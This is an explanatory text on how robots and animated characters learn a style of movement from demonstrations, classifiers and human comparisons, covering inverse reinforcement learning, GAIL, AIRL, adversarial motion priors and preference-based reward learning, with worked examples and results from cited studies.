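Each learned style worked on all nine test maps in the obstacle task. The features made this possible, because being close to an obstacle or facing it means the same thing on any map. To reuse a style, the designer keeps the weights, and the computer measures the features on the new map and solves the forward problem again. A reward that stored a separate number for each patch of floor would not have worked on a new map.

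Some of the nine maps may not have been new to the learner. When a style failed in a situation, Lee and Popović added a corrected example for that situation and fitted the weights again, so some of the three examples may have come from failures on the test maps. Lee and Popović do show the normal style working on at least one map that had no training examples.

They also applied the bomb styles to a different sequence of bombs, and then to an open map where the floor gradually falls away. Some features measure the distance to each bomb, so someone presumably had to decide what would count as a bomb on a crumbling floor. This resembles the correspondence problem, but with two environments to match instead of two bodies.

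Corrections from the same map are quick to add because the algorithm can reuse the policies it has already computed. They also provide a different kind of evidence from the first examples, which show only how the demonstrator moved. A designer corrects a character after watching it move and disliking something, so a correction is a judgement about the character's own movement.

A designer can also change the learned reward directly. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for a simulated four-legged robot in winding corridors. The demonstrations came from a scripted controller designed to head for the goal and avoid the walls, with 12 per cent of its actions taken at random. The reward measures how familiar a state is, based on how well a neural network trained on those runs can reconstruct it. The researchers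 added 972 patches concerning position, lanes and crowding. The reward in the corridors had been the same on the left and the right, but after the patches it was 5.71 times as high on the right.

The lane patches were probably meant to have this effect, but the preference for the right came from the patches, not the demonstrations. Anyone using a corrected reward should therefore record which parts came from which source. The researchers also avoid the question of how to score an unfamiliar gait. When they query the reward at a new position, they copy the sixteen joint values from the nearest demonstrated state, so they only score poses that appeared in the demonstrations.

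Lee and Popović made further styles by interpolating between the reward weights for the normal and playful styles. Blending rewards avoids the problem with mixing policies. Suppose one style has a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on smoothness, which makes gait A best, and another has the opposite weights, which makes gait C best. If a third gait, B, is best when both weights are 0.5, the robot uses B on every stride.

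However, the style doesn't change gradually in this example. The robot uses gait A until smoothness has 29 per cent of the total weight, B until smoothness has 71 per cent, and then C. A character with 500 clips has many more behaviours between the extremes, but a small change in the blend, such as one meant to make the robot slightly more playful, could still have no effect or a large one. In related work on adjustable expression, *EMoG* (2026) generates gaits modulated by emotion for humanoid robots.

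Lee and Popović describe the learned characters as satisfactory, but they did not run a user study, so we don't know whether other viewers would recognise the playful style as playful or prefer it to the normal one. They also chose the features themselves, so a viewer who cares about something else, such as the noise of footsteps, would need different features.

### A reward learned on flat ground

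Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Infer and Adapt*, worked with a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot with 14 joints. They wanted to know whether a reward learned from walking on flat ground would help the robot learn to walk on rough ground. The demonstrations did not come from a person. The researchers obtained them as follows:

1. They computed a walking motion by inverse kinematics, which finds joint angles that put the body and feet in the desired places. It ignores forces, so a real robot might not be able to perform the motion.
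2. They trained a controller in simulation to follow this reference motion, using a hand-written reward for matching its joint angles, centre of mass and pelvis orientation.
3. They recorded the trained controller and inferred a reward from the recordings.

If the inferred reward reflects anyone's taste in walking, it is the taste of whoever designed the reference motion and the tracking reward. This arrangement let the researchers produce as many accurate recordings as they needed, including the actions, which motion capture of a person doesn't provide.

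Their method uses the average reward per step instead of a discounted total:

ρ(π) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ].

Wu and colleagues chose averaging because a recording doesn't include a discount factor, and guessing the wrong one can badly distort the inferred reward. That precaution is sensible with a human walker, but they had trained this demonstrator themselves, using a discount factor of 0.99. Averaging also doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because the added terms still cancel over a long walk.

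A neural network represents the reward. The algorithm improves the policy only a little before each reward update, which takes much less computing than solving the whole forward problem every time.

On flat ground, the learned policy looked the same as the demonstrator. It scored 483 to the demonstrator's 447 on a measure of how closely the pelvis and centre of mass followed the reference motion. In the published version, Wu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator scored lower because its training had discounted later rewards.

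The network receives the reference motion as well as the robot's joint angles and velocities, so it may have learned to reward closeness to the reference, which is roughly what the hand-written tracking reward already did. Such a reward would still be useful on rough ground, but the method would have recovered an engineer's instruction to follow a particular walk rather than a general rule about good walking.

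### Looking inside the reward

A neural network's weights don't show which features of a walk it rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, simpler network to predict the learned reward from a list of named features, including pelvis pitch, foot forces and the velocity of the centre of mass. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the second network's output. Applying the method directly to the original reward had given no meaningful result.

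The four most important features were the sideways velocity of the centre of mass, the pitch of the pelvis, and the forces on the left and right feet. The importance of some features rose and fell with the steps, as expected in a regular walk. Wu and colleagues think pelvis pitch matters because it helps keep the robot stable.

One weakness of the analysis for studying style is that the second network's weights must all be positive, so its predicted reward can only rise as a feature rises. A preference for a moderate lean of the pelvis doesn't fit that form, nor does the second walker's preference for moderate speed. Wu and colleagues argue that this restriction doesn't make the approximation less accurate, but they give no figure for how closely the two networks agree. The importance scores are a reasonable guide to what to look at next, but reading them as a list of preferences would be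 risky.

### What changed on rough ground

Wu and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on uneven ground. They wrote the baseline reward by hand to encourage forward speed and staying upright, and to penalise large actions. The alternative, which they call the adaptive reward, is the baseline plus the learned reward. The table shows the average forward speed of the robot's centre of mass.

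| Terrain | Maximum height of terrain | Baseline reward | Learned reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly perturbed | 0.2 m | 0.26 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
| Gradually perturbed | 0.3 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Gravel | 0.1 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.91 m/s |

The speed at least doubled on every terrain. Wu and colleagues also report faster learning and more natural movement, whereas the baseline robot crossed the terrain jerkily. This is evidence that a reward learned on flat ground can be useful on other terrain, even though in theory it could have been worthless there.

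But speed doesn't measure which style people prefer. A person walking beside the robot might prefer 0.4 metres a second to 0.9, and Wu and colleagues call the higher speed undesirable on rough ground because it makes the robot less stable. With the learned reward, the robot drifted farther to the side and its sideways velocity varied more. It also began to hop, with both feet briefly off the ground in each step.

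The learned policy had walked normally on flat ground, so the hopping came from using the reward in new conditions. One likely reason is that the demonstrations contained few or no moments with both feet in the air, and so gave little information about how to score them. The added reward for forward speed may also have made hopping worthwhile.

The balance between the two rewards was also somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues simply added them, although the scale of a learned reward depends partly on the method. In a later paper, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Teach*, write the objective of this kind of learning as

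max over r, min over π: E_demonstrator[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r),

where H is the entropy of the policy and ψ is a penalty that prevents the reward from growing without limit. A weaker penalty could give a larger reward, which would then count for more when an engineer adds it to a reward for speed.

Wu and colleagues tried to stop the hopping by adding three terms that reward the robot for keeping its pelvis orientation, pelvis pitch and centre-of-mass velocity close to those of the reference walk on flat ground. Each term has the form exp(−distance from the reference), so it is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The terms reduced the hopping and made the walk steadier.

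Their analysis helped the researchers choose these terms, which is a practical benefit of being able to inspect a reward. But they also chose them after watching the robot and deciding that its movement was undesirable, as Lee and Popović did when they corrected their characters. Adding the same terms to the baseline, without the learned reward, also gave a steadier walk. The table of speeds doesn't include that combination, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain in speed required inverse reinforcement learning and how much an engineer could have got by telling the robot to stay close to the reference walk.

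Policies trained on several terrains also crossed wave-shaped ground of random heights without further training. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the learned reward, but training on varied ground could also explain it.

### Later tests on a real robot

*Infer and Adapt* leaves tests on a physical Cassie for future work. The group's next method, *Learn to Teach*, addresses one obstacle to such tests, the noise in a real robot's sensors. In a simulator, a "teacher" policy receives the exact state, while a "student" policy learns from the teacher's experience but receives only noisy measurements.

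In the inverse reinforcement learning version, the teacher learns from an inferred reward. Wu and colleagues wanted to train the student on an inferred reward of its own, but found that this did not work well in practice. The student never collects its own experience, so its reward has to score movements that are missing from the teacher's data, and sensor noise makes this harder. They instead had the student copy the teacher's actions or use the teacher's value estimates.

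Georgia Tech (2026) reports that a tall humanoid walked across sand, soggy grass and gravel, and up slopes and stairs, using a controller whose development Feiyang Wu led. The controller had not been trained on some of these surfaces. The walking is impressive, but it doesn't test the learned reward from *Infer and Adapt*. When the group tested *Learn to Teach* on a physical humanoid called Digit, they used the version that starts with a reward supplied by an engineer.

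### Drivers who demonstrate their own style

In research on cars, the demonstrator can be the person who will later use the car. In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard (2015) observe that people differ in what they find comfortable. Some like sporty driving with strong acceleration, and others like a relaxed ride. Acceleration, distance to other cars and speed during lane changes contribute to a driving style.

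Kuderer and his colleagues had the user drive the car, inferred the weights of a cost function from the driving, and used the same weights to compute new trajectories. Using data from real drivers, they learned cost functions that reproduced different driving styles.

An earlier paper, *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, also proposes that experts demonstrate their preferences instead of encoding them. This assumes that experts demonstrate what they prefer, which is more plausible for a car than for a walking robot. The car has the same engine, brakes and weight whoever is driving, so there is no correspondence problem between the expert's body and the robot's, and a sore knee is less likely to affect the demonstration. The expert also knows that the car will learn from the demonstration.

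Her role still changes when the car takes over. A driver knows when she is about to brake or turn and can brace herself, but a passenger often can't, and she may also be reading. Suppose her discomfort equals the square of the acceleration when she drives, and twice that when she is a passenger. If each unit of acceleration is worth 4 to her in time saved, she will drive at an acceleration of 2 but want the car to use only 1. A method that fitted her driving perfectly would give her a car that accelerates twice as hard as she likes.

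To detect this, a researcher would have to let her ride in the car and ask whether she wants it to drive more gently. With a walking robot, both the body and the role change, so the researcher has even more reason to have the person watch the robot before accepting the learned reward.

### Setting the style without inferring it

Much recent work on legged robots obtains a style without inferring anyone's reward. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (Peng, Bao and Zhou, 2025) uses hand-written reward terms for human-like features of walking, such as a straight knee while the leg bears weight and an arm swing coordinated with the legs, and needs no motion capture. The policy could stand, walk and run in simulation, and tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid confirmed standing, walking and the change from walking to standing. Engineers can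 read and adjust such terms, but they have to know in advance what makes a walk look right.

A user could also set some parts of a style directly. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), linked oscillators determine the order in which a four-legged robot moves its legs, and the policy controls body height and foot clearance through the same interface. The researchers used one reward for all 11 gaits and every terrain. It encourages the robot to keep to the commanded speed and penalises unwanted body movement, mechanical power and abrupt changes in its actions. They didn't need a style reward for each gait. For someone who already knows she wants a trot with a low body, this is simpler than inferring a reward from demonstrations.

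The same study ranks the gaits on different terrains and notes that the rankings depend on the reward and its weights. A higher weight on mechanical power could change which gait ranks first on grass, even if people's opinions of the gaits stayed the same. A user would therefore need to know the weights before treating the top-ranked gait as a recommendation.

Robots that do use a learned style reward usually combine it with rewards that an engineer wrote, as Cassie's training did. In *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026), the total is

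r = α_T × task reward + α_S × style reward + α_R × smoothness reward,

where the style reward comes from a classifier that compares the robot's movement with recorded examples. The demonstrations affect only the middle term. An engineer sets the three α values, and with them how much style the robot should give up to complete the task. Someone who would happily wait longer for a more graceful robot has no way to express that in the recordings.

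Copying may be enough if the policy will run on the same body and ground as in the demonstrations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, trained policies for a real four-legged robot from a few seconds of demonstration, without any practice in a simulator or on the robot. They argue that so little data can be enough because a steady gait brings the body back to nearly the same state on every stride. A short recording therefore covers most of the states the robot will meet, and small errors need not build up as they do in the worst cases for copying. They describe the resulting policies as reasonably robust.

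A designer who has a recording she likes could start by copying it if the robot and floor are the same as in the recording. She would have more reason to learn a reward if the robot had to go around obstacles that weren't in the recording, as Lee and Popović's characters did, or if she wanted a style between two recorded ones.

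## Learning style with a classifier that tells demonstrations from imitations

Many robots now get their style reward from a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether a piece of movement came from a recording or from the robot. The reward is higher when the classifier rates the robot's movement as more likely to be a recording. Nobody has to choose weights for the features of a style, and the computer doesn't have to solve a complete forward problem for every guess at the reward, as it does in Abbeel and Ng's loop. However, the reward may mean very little after training.

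### Training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method, usually called GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, a policy produces movement instead:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record its states and actions.
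2. Adjust the classifier so that its output D(s, a) moves towards 1 for demonstrated pairs of state and action, and towards 0 for the policy's pairs.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.
4. Go back to step 1.

(Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite labels, with D near 1 for the policy.)

Suppose a walker uses gait B on 60 per cent of her walks and gaits A and C on 20 per cent each. For any gait, the best possible classifier outputs the share of her walks that use it, divided by the sum of that share and the robot's.

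| Robot's use of A, B and C | Classifier's output for A, B and C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.38, 0.64, 0.38 | B |
| Always B | 1, 0.38, 1 | A and C |
| 20, 60 and 20 per cent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | All equal |

The reward for a gait therefore depends on how often the robot currently uses it. Gait B earns the most when the robot uses it too rarely and the least when the robot uses nothing else. Ho and Ermon limit how much the policy can change in one update, which helps keep it from swinging between these extremes.

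### Why the policy ends up matching the demonstrator

The proof uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. For the walker who starts on her left foot and always steps, with γ = 0.9, ρ is 5.26 for stepping from the left foot, 4.74 for stepping from the right and zero for standing. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in state s gives the probability of a.

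Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Written with rewards instead of costs, it looks for the reward r that minimises

max over π of [ H(π) + Σ r(s, a) × (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) ],

where H is the policy's entropy and ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Suppose the policy stands still more often than she does. Lowering the reward for standing then makes the expression smaller, so r can't be the minimum yet. If she stands more often than the policy, raising the reward does the same. The search can settle only where the two occupancy measures agree for every state and action. In the maximum entropy method, the weights were the multipliers that made average features match. Here every pair of state and action is in effect a feature, and its reward is the multiplier.

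That result allows any reward function, which doesn't work with real recordings. Most postures never appear in a few minutes of walking, and a robot that matched the recording exactly could never enter them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the reward function. They prove that inferring a penalised reward and then optimising it is equivalent to minimising the gap between the two occupancy measures, minus the policy's entropy, and that the penalty determines how the gap is measured. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the gap is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations.

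GAIL's penalty leads to the classifier. For each pair, training the classifier means maximising

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D).

The slope is zero when ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), which gives D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the rule behind the table. Substituting this D into the expression and summing over all pairs gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two occupancy measures are the same. A mixture of A and C satisfied feature matching in place of the second walker's moderate gait, but its divergence from that gait would be above zero as long as the classifier's input includes her speed at each stride.

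On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL's policy nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed less data on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needs a great deal of practice in the simulator, about as much as it took to train the demonstrator. All the demonstrators were programs with a known cost function, so the tests measure imitation and don't show whether GAIL can learn what people want.

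When the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so every action earns the same reward, 0.69, and every policy is optimal under that reward. An engineer can still use the trained policy to make the robot walk, but the final classifier may be useless for training another robot. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count GAIL as fully inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

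In practice, training ends before the policy matches the recording perfectly, so the final classifier still scores some movements higher than others. Those differences in score mostly reflect where the last policy differed from the recording, much like the first weights in Abbeel and Ng's loop.

### A classifier that leaves a reward behind

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier's form so that a usable reward would remain. Their method, AIRL, puts the policy's own action probabilities into the formula:

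D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) ).

The network learns only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), or f plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability for the action, so f is the logarithm of her policy. For the soft-optimal walker who steps 73 per cent of the time, f is −0.31 for stepping and −1.31 for standing. The difference of 1 is the true difference between her rewards for the two actions.

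The logarithm of a policy always explains the behaviour it came from, but as a reward it mainly tells a robot to copy the demonstrator's actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, which cannot change the best policy in the original setting. If h captures all the shaping, the engineer can discard h and reuse g.

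Suppose a walker has a reward of 1 in left stance and 0 in right stance, perhaps because her right knee is sore, with γ = 0.9. If she is soft-optimal, she chooses the action that ends on her left foot 71 per cent of the time, whichever foot she is on. The logarithms of the probabilities are −0.34 for ending on the left and −1.24 for ending on the right, a difference of 0.9. Only the term γh(s′) can produce this difference, so h must be 1 higher for the left foot. The two actions that end on the left, one from each foot, have the same f, so g(s) − h(s) must be the same for both feet. Therefore g is also 1 higher for the left foot, which matches her true preference.

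Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the soft value plus a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has only one possible result.
- Chains of links connect all the states, in the sense used for state-only rewards earlier.
- Training has reached the optimal f.

The first condition is the hardest to accept for walking. The earlier walker, who earned 1 for stepping and 0 for standing on either foot, doesn't meet it.

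In their most relevant experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards and inferred a reward from its running. They then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy transferred directly from the healthy body to the injured one scored −58.8 and didn't move forward.

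The healthy ant ran sideways. With two legs disabled, it turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The reward thus transferred the task to the new body, but not the way of moving. That was the right outcome in this test, but it would have disappointed someone who liked the sideways run.

Making the reward depend only on the state can also make the imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, the demonstrator scored 1,811, AIRL with a reward for states and actions scored 1,840, and the state-only version scored 892. Fu and colleagues also warn that rewards from late in training tend to fit the latest policy and are hard to optimise from scratch. They partly address this by training the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

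### Adversarial motion priors

Motion capture records no torques, so a classifier that needs actions can't use it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) instead matched how often each change from one state to the next occurs. In *AMP* (adversarial motion priors), Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to animated characters and added a task. They wanted a character to adopt the general manner of a set of clips, which they call a style, without following any one clip.

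Their classifier receives two successive states. For each one it gets the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It gets no information about the task. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's own, and the style reward is

r_style = max[ 0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)² ].

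| Classifier output D | Style reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (looks recorded) | 1 |
| 0 (could be either) | 0.75 |
| −1 (looks generated) | 0 |

The best classifier outputs (p_E − p_π)/(p_E + p_π), where p_E and p_π are how often a transition occurs in the recordings and in the character's movement. When the two match perfectly, the output is 0 and the style reward is 0.75 for every transition. GAIL's reward also becomes constant at a perfect match.

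The character's total reward is w_G × task reward + w_S × style reward, and Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. They also penalise the classifier if its output changes steeply around recorded movements, since a steep slope can make the policy overshoot them. Of the components they tested, this penalty mattered most, and training fluctuated badly without it.

In one task, a humanoid had to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 metres a second. Trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight actors, it walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 metres a second and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had programmed the changes of gait. It scored 0.90 out of a possible 1. Trained on walking clips alone, it never ran, even when the target speed required it, and scored 0.46. It also learned to cross the scene like a zombie from a single 18-second clip of someone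 walking that way.

The method can also combine clips. Given separate recordings of walking and punching, the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. However, Peng and colleagues report that the method tends to imitate only a few of the behaviours in a large collection. If a person's recordings include both a brisk and a leisurely walk, the robot could end up using only one.

### From a German shepherd to a robot

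Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the method to a real four-legged robot, the A1, in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022). They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and fitted the motions to the robot's proportions by inverse kinematics. The task reward, for following commanded speeds and turns, had a weight of 0.35, and the style reward had a weight of 0.65. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor.

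They compared this with a hand-built reward by Nikita Rudin and others that has 13 style terms, such as penalties for torque, sudden changes of action and collisions. They trained a third policy on the task reward alone. The table gives the cost of transport in simulation, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed.

| Commanded speed | Motion prior | Hand-built reward | Task reward only |
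|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy trained with the motion prior used 21 to 32 per cent less energy per distance travelled than the one trained with the hand-built reward. Both matched the commanded speed about equally well, though the motion-prior policy ran a little slow and the other a little fast. The policy trained without any style reward followed the commands best, but it did so by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground, and the researchers judged it too dangerous to use on the real robot.

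On the physical A1, the policy with the motion prior followed changing commands for speed and turning, including speeds at which the dog had never been recorded, and steered through a course with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres a second, the robot changed from a pace to a canter. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy saving to evolution, which gave dogs efficient gaits that the policy learned. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The hand-built reward had only a tiny penalty on torque, and a larger one might have closed some of the gap in energy use. Escontrela and colleagues measured speed and energy, but not whether people liked the dog's gait on a robot.

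### Humanoids, hard pushes and rough ground

Later work has kept this arrangement but changed the data given to the classifier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADP* that AMP compares only the visible geometry of movement. Their classifier for a humanoid instead receives short stretches of data on the centre of mass, the body's momentum, and the forces and timing of foot contact. Compared with AMP, the robot could withstand a 16.7 per cent stronger push at an 80 per cent survival rate, recovered in 47.9 per cent less time, and followed commanded speeds with 35.4 per cent less error.

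A robot that recovers in half the time is safer to be around. But an optimisation program generated the reference movements in this study, so "style" here means whatever that program was set up to produce. There was no human or animal demonstrator whose taste the classifier could have learned.

*Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) keeps AMP's style reward, which encourages the robot to match the reference motion's pattern of positions and velocities, and adds a third reward for softening impacts.

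A strong prior can also restrict a robot's movement too much. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion Prior* (2026) reports that a prior makes learning faster and smoother for some of the five gaits the paper demonstrates on a real humanoid. But the paper argues that a strong prior would probably make the robot too cautious for running, which needs large movements and time in the air.

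*Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) found a more serious failure. The researchers trained AMP with nearly the same hand-written rewards as their own method, plus the classifier's reward. In repeated trials, the policies followed commands poorly, stuck too closely to the reference movement or lost any coherent gait. They argue that the classifier favours movement like that in the flat-ground recordings, while a robot crossing an obstacle has to lift its feet in ways those recordings never show. AMP was a competitor to their own method, and they used the same coefficients as in their other comparisons, so tuning it separately might have helped. Their explanation still fits the formula, which doesn't account for good reasons to depart from the clips.

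### Whose preference is it?

An adversarial motion prior scores how closely a movement resembles a collection of clips that someone chose. When Peng and colleagues left running out of the collection, their character avoided running. The classifier cannot distinguish a movement that the demonstrator would reject from one that nobody happened to record.

The same problem would arise with the woman with the sore knee. A classifier trained on her short steps gives longer steps lower scores because they differ from hers. If she later mentions her sore knee, an observer who fitted a cost function can remove the pain term and compute a new walk. The classifier has no pain term, so the engineer would need new recordings.

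The classifier also gives little help when the robot can't reproduce the recorded movement. If a walker always uses gait B and the robot can manage only A and C, an ideal classifier outputs −1 for both, and each earns a style reward of 0. A real network's output changes more gradually, so one of the two may score higher because its joint angles and velocities are closer to B's, but the walker may care about something else.

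So the method doesn't infer the kind of preference needed to choose a new gait, though a preference can still enter through the choice of clips. Someone who watches a dozen recordings and picks the one she would like her robot to imitate has made a judgement about the robot, which is better evidence of what she wants from it than film of her own walk. The method then reproduces every feature of that clip that the classifier receives as input, including a speed or an arm swing she never noticed.

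The practical case is strong where the designer already has suitable recordings. *PALo* (2025), a study of posture in four-legged robots, explains that hand-written rewards take expertise and repeated tuning, and that robots still find loopholes in them. Escontrela and colleagues replaced 13 hand-written reward terms with less than five seconds of motion data. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), which applies AMP to a top-heavy humanoid built for its looks, adds that an engineer can quickly spot what has gone wrong by visually comparing the robot with the reference movement.

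Changing the style means changing the clips and training again. Peng and colleagues trained a new classifier for every policy. They think one classifier could in principle serve several tasks, but each classifier is trained partly on the movements of a policy learning one particular task, which may make it less useful for others.

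## Learning style from comparisons and corrections

A designer without suitable recordings can ask a person to compare two of the robot's own movements. The person's answer is about how the robot moves, so nobody has to work out how preferences about moving a human body apply to the robot.

Sometimes people can't give a useful demonstration. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often find a robot arm with many joints too difficult to operate. Someone who can't walk without an exoskeleton, a motorised frame strapped to the legs, can't show it how she would like to walk.

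Even people who can demonstrate a task may want a robot to do it differently. According to Bıyık and colleagues, a 2017 study by Basu and others suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose the person watches the robot use gait A and then gait C. The usual model of her answer is the exponential rule with two options:

P(she prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_C)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_C))).

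The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. She picks A half the time if the rewards are equal, 73 per cent of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is higher by 3. The computer then fits the weights to her answers by maximum likelihood, as before.

Her own use of gait B had left the smoothness weight anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5 times the speed weight. If she prefers A to C and makes no errors, then

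1.0w₁ + 0.2w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.9w₂, or w₂ < w₁.

The ratio of the smoothness weight to the speed weight is now limited to between 0.4 and 1, which narrows the wedge from 46 to 23 degrees. Gait E beats gait B only if this ratio is more than 1.33, so the robot should choose B over E, although nobody has asked her to compare them and she has never seen it use E.

If she sometimes makes errors, a single answer only shifts the odds. When she chooses A once, weights of 4 on speed and 2 on smoothness become about four times as plausible as before, relative to the opposite weights. Three such answers would make them 67 times as plausible if her errors were independent. Her errors may not be independent, because a person who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it.

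In this calculation, the upper limit of 1 comes from her opinion of the robot, but the lower limit of 0.4 comes from her own walk, which her knee may have affected. A cautious designer would also show her the robot using A and B. If she prefers B, the lower limit is still 0.4, but both limits then come from her judgements of the robot.

### Happy, sad and hesitant arms

Zhou and Dragan used comparisons to teach a robot arm to look happy, sad or hesitant while it does ordinary work. The arm chooses the movement x that minimises

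C(x) = C_style(x) + λ C_task(x).

The task cost adds up the squared changes between successive arm positions, so it is lowest for short, even movements. Separate constraints make the arm reach its goal without collisions, whatever the style. The weight λ sets how much efficiency counts relative to style.

They tried two forms of style cost. One is a weighted sum of hand-made features, including the gripper's height, its angle and its distance from the base, which they had derived from recordings of an actress. For the hesitant style, they added the arm's speed in each part of the movement. The other is a small neural network that receives the arm's positions and timing and needs no hand-made features. Both learned in the same way:

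1. The computer finds the best movement under the current style cost.
2. It makes variations by shifting one randomly chosen point of the movement and smoothing out the change. Without them, the movements in each pair would look almost the same.
3. An expert sees pairs of movements and picks the one that looks more like the target style, such as the sadder one.
4. The computer adjusts the style cost to make those answers more probable, and the process repeats.

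The researchers trained the happy and sad costs on 16 answers each and the hesitant cost on 15. They created more training data by rotating both movements in a pair about the vertical axis and reusing the answer, since turning the whole scene shouldn't change which movement looks sadder. This helped prevent the neural network from overfitting to particular start and goal positions.

The weights on the hand-made features were as follows. Because these are costs, a negative weight encourages more of the feature.

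| Style | Distance from base | Height | Angle from vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.03 | −0.79 | 0.38 |
| Sad | 0.97 | 0.42 | −0.50 |

For the hesitant style, the cost function with hand-made features made the arm move quickly at first and slow down near the goal, while the neural network cost function made it start slowly and then speed up. Both could pass for hesitation, since a person may hesitate before starting to move or just before touching something.

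In the first of two online studies, 60 people each watched the arm either carry an object, put one down or hand one over, with start and goal positions not used in training. They saw movements from both learned costs and from the task cost alone, and rated how happy, sad and hesitant each looked on a seven-point scale. Movements from both learned costs scored higher on the intended style than those from the task cost alone, with no reliable difference between the two learned costs. When participants had to pick the most expressive movement, they favoured the hand-made features for happy and sad, and the neural network for hesitant.

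Before seeing any rating scales, participants also described the movements in their own words. They often called the sad movements "tired" or "depressed" and the plain ones "normal". In the second study, 30 people ranked happy, sad, hesitant and plain movements from most to least expressive of each style. The movements generated from the learned costs again did better than the plain movement, and the happy style was the easiest to identify.

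These results are good evidence that about 16 answers can teach an arm a recognisable style. However, the expert and the participants only judged how sad the arm looked. They did not say whether they would want an arm to move that way when handing them a cup.

*ELEGNT* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people like. It compares expressive and functional movements on a non-humanoid robot. Averaged over all tasks and measures, people rated the expressive movements 56 out of 100 and the functional ones 29. The difference was largest for whether the robot seemed to have a character, and smaller but still clear for whether people wanted to interact with it. These are averages, so some people could still much prefer the functional movements.

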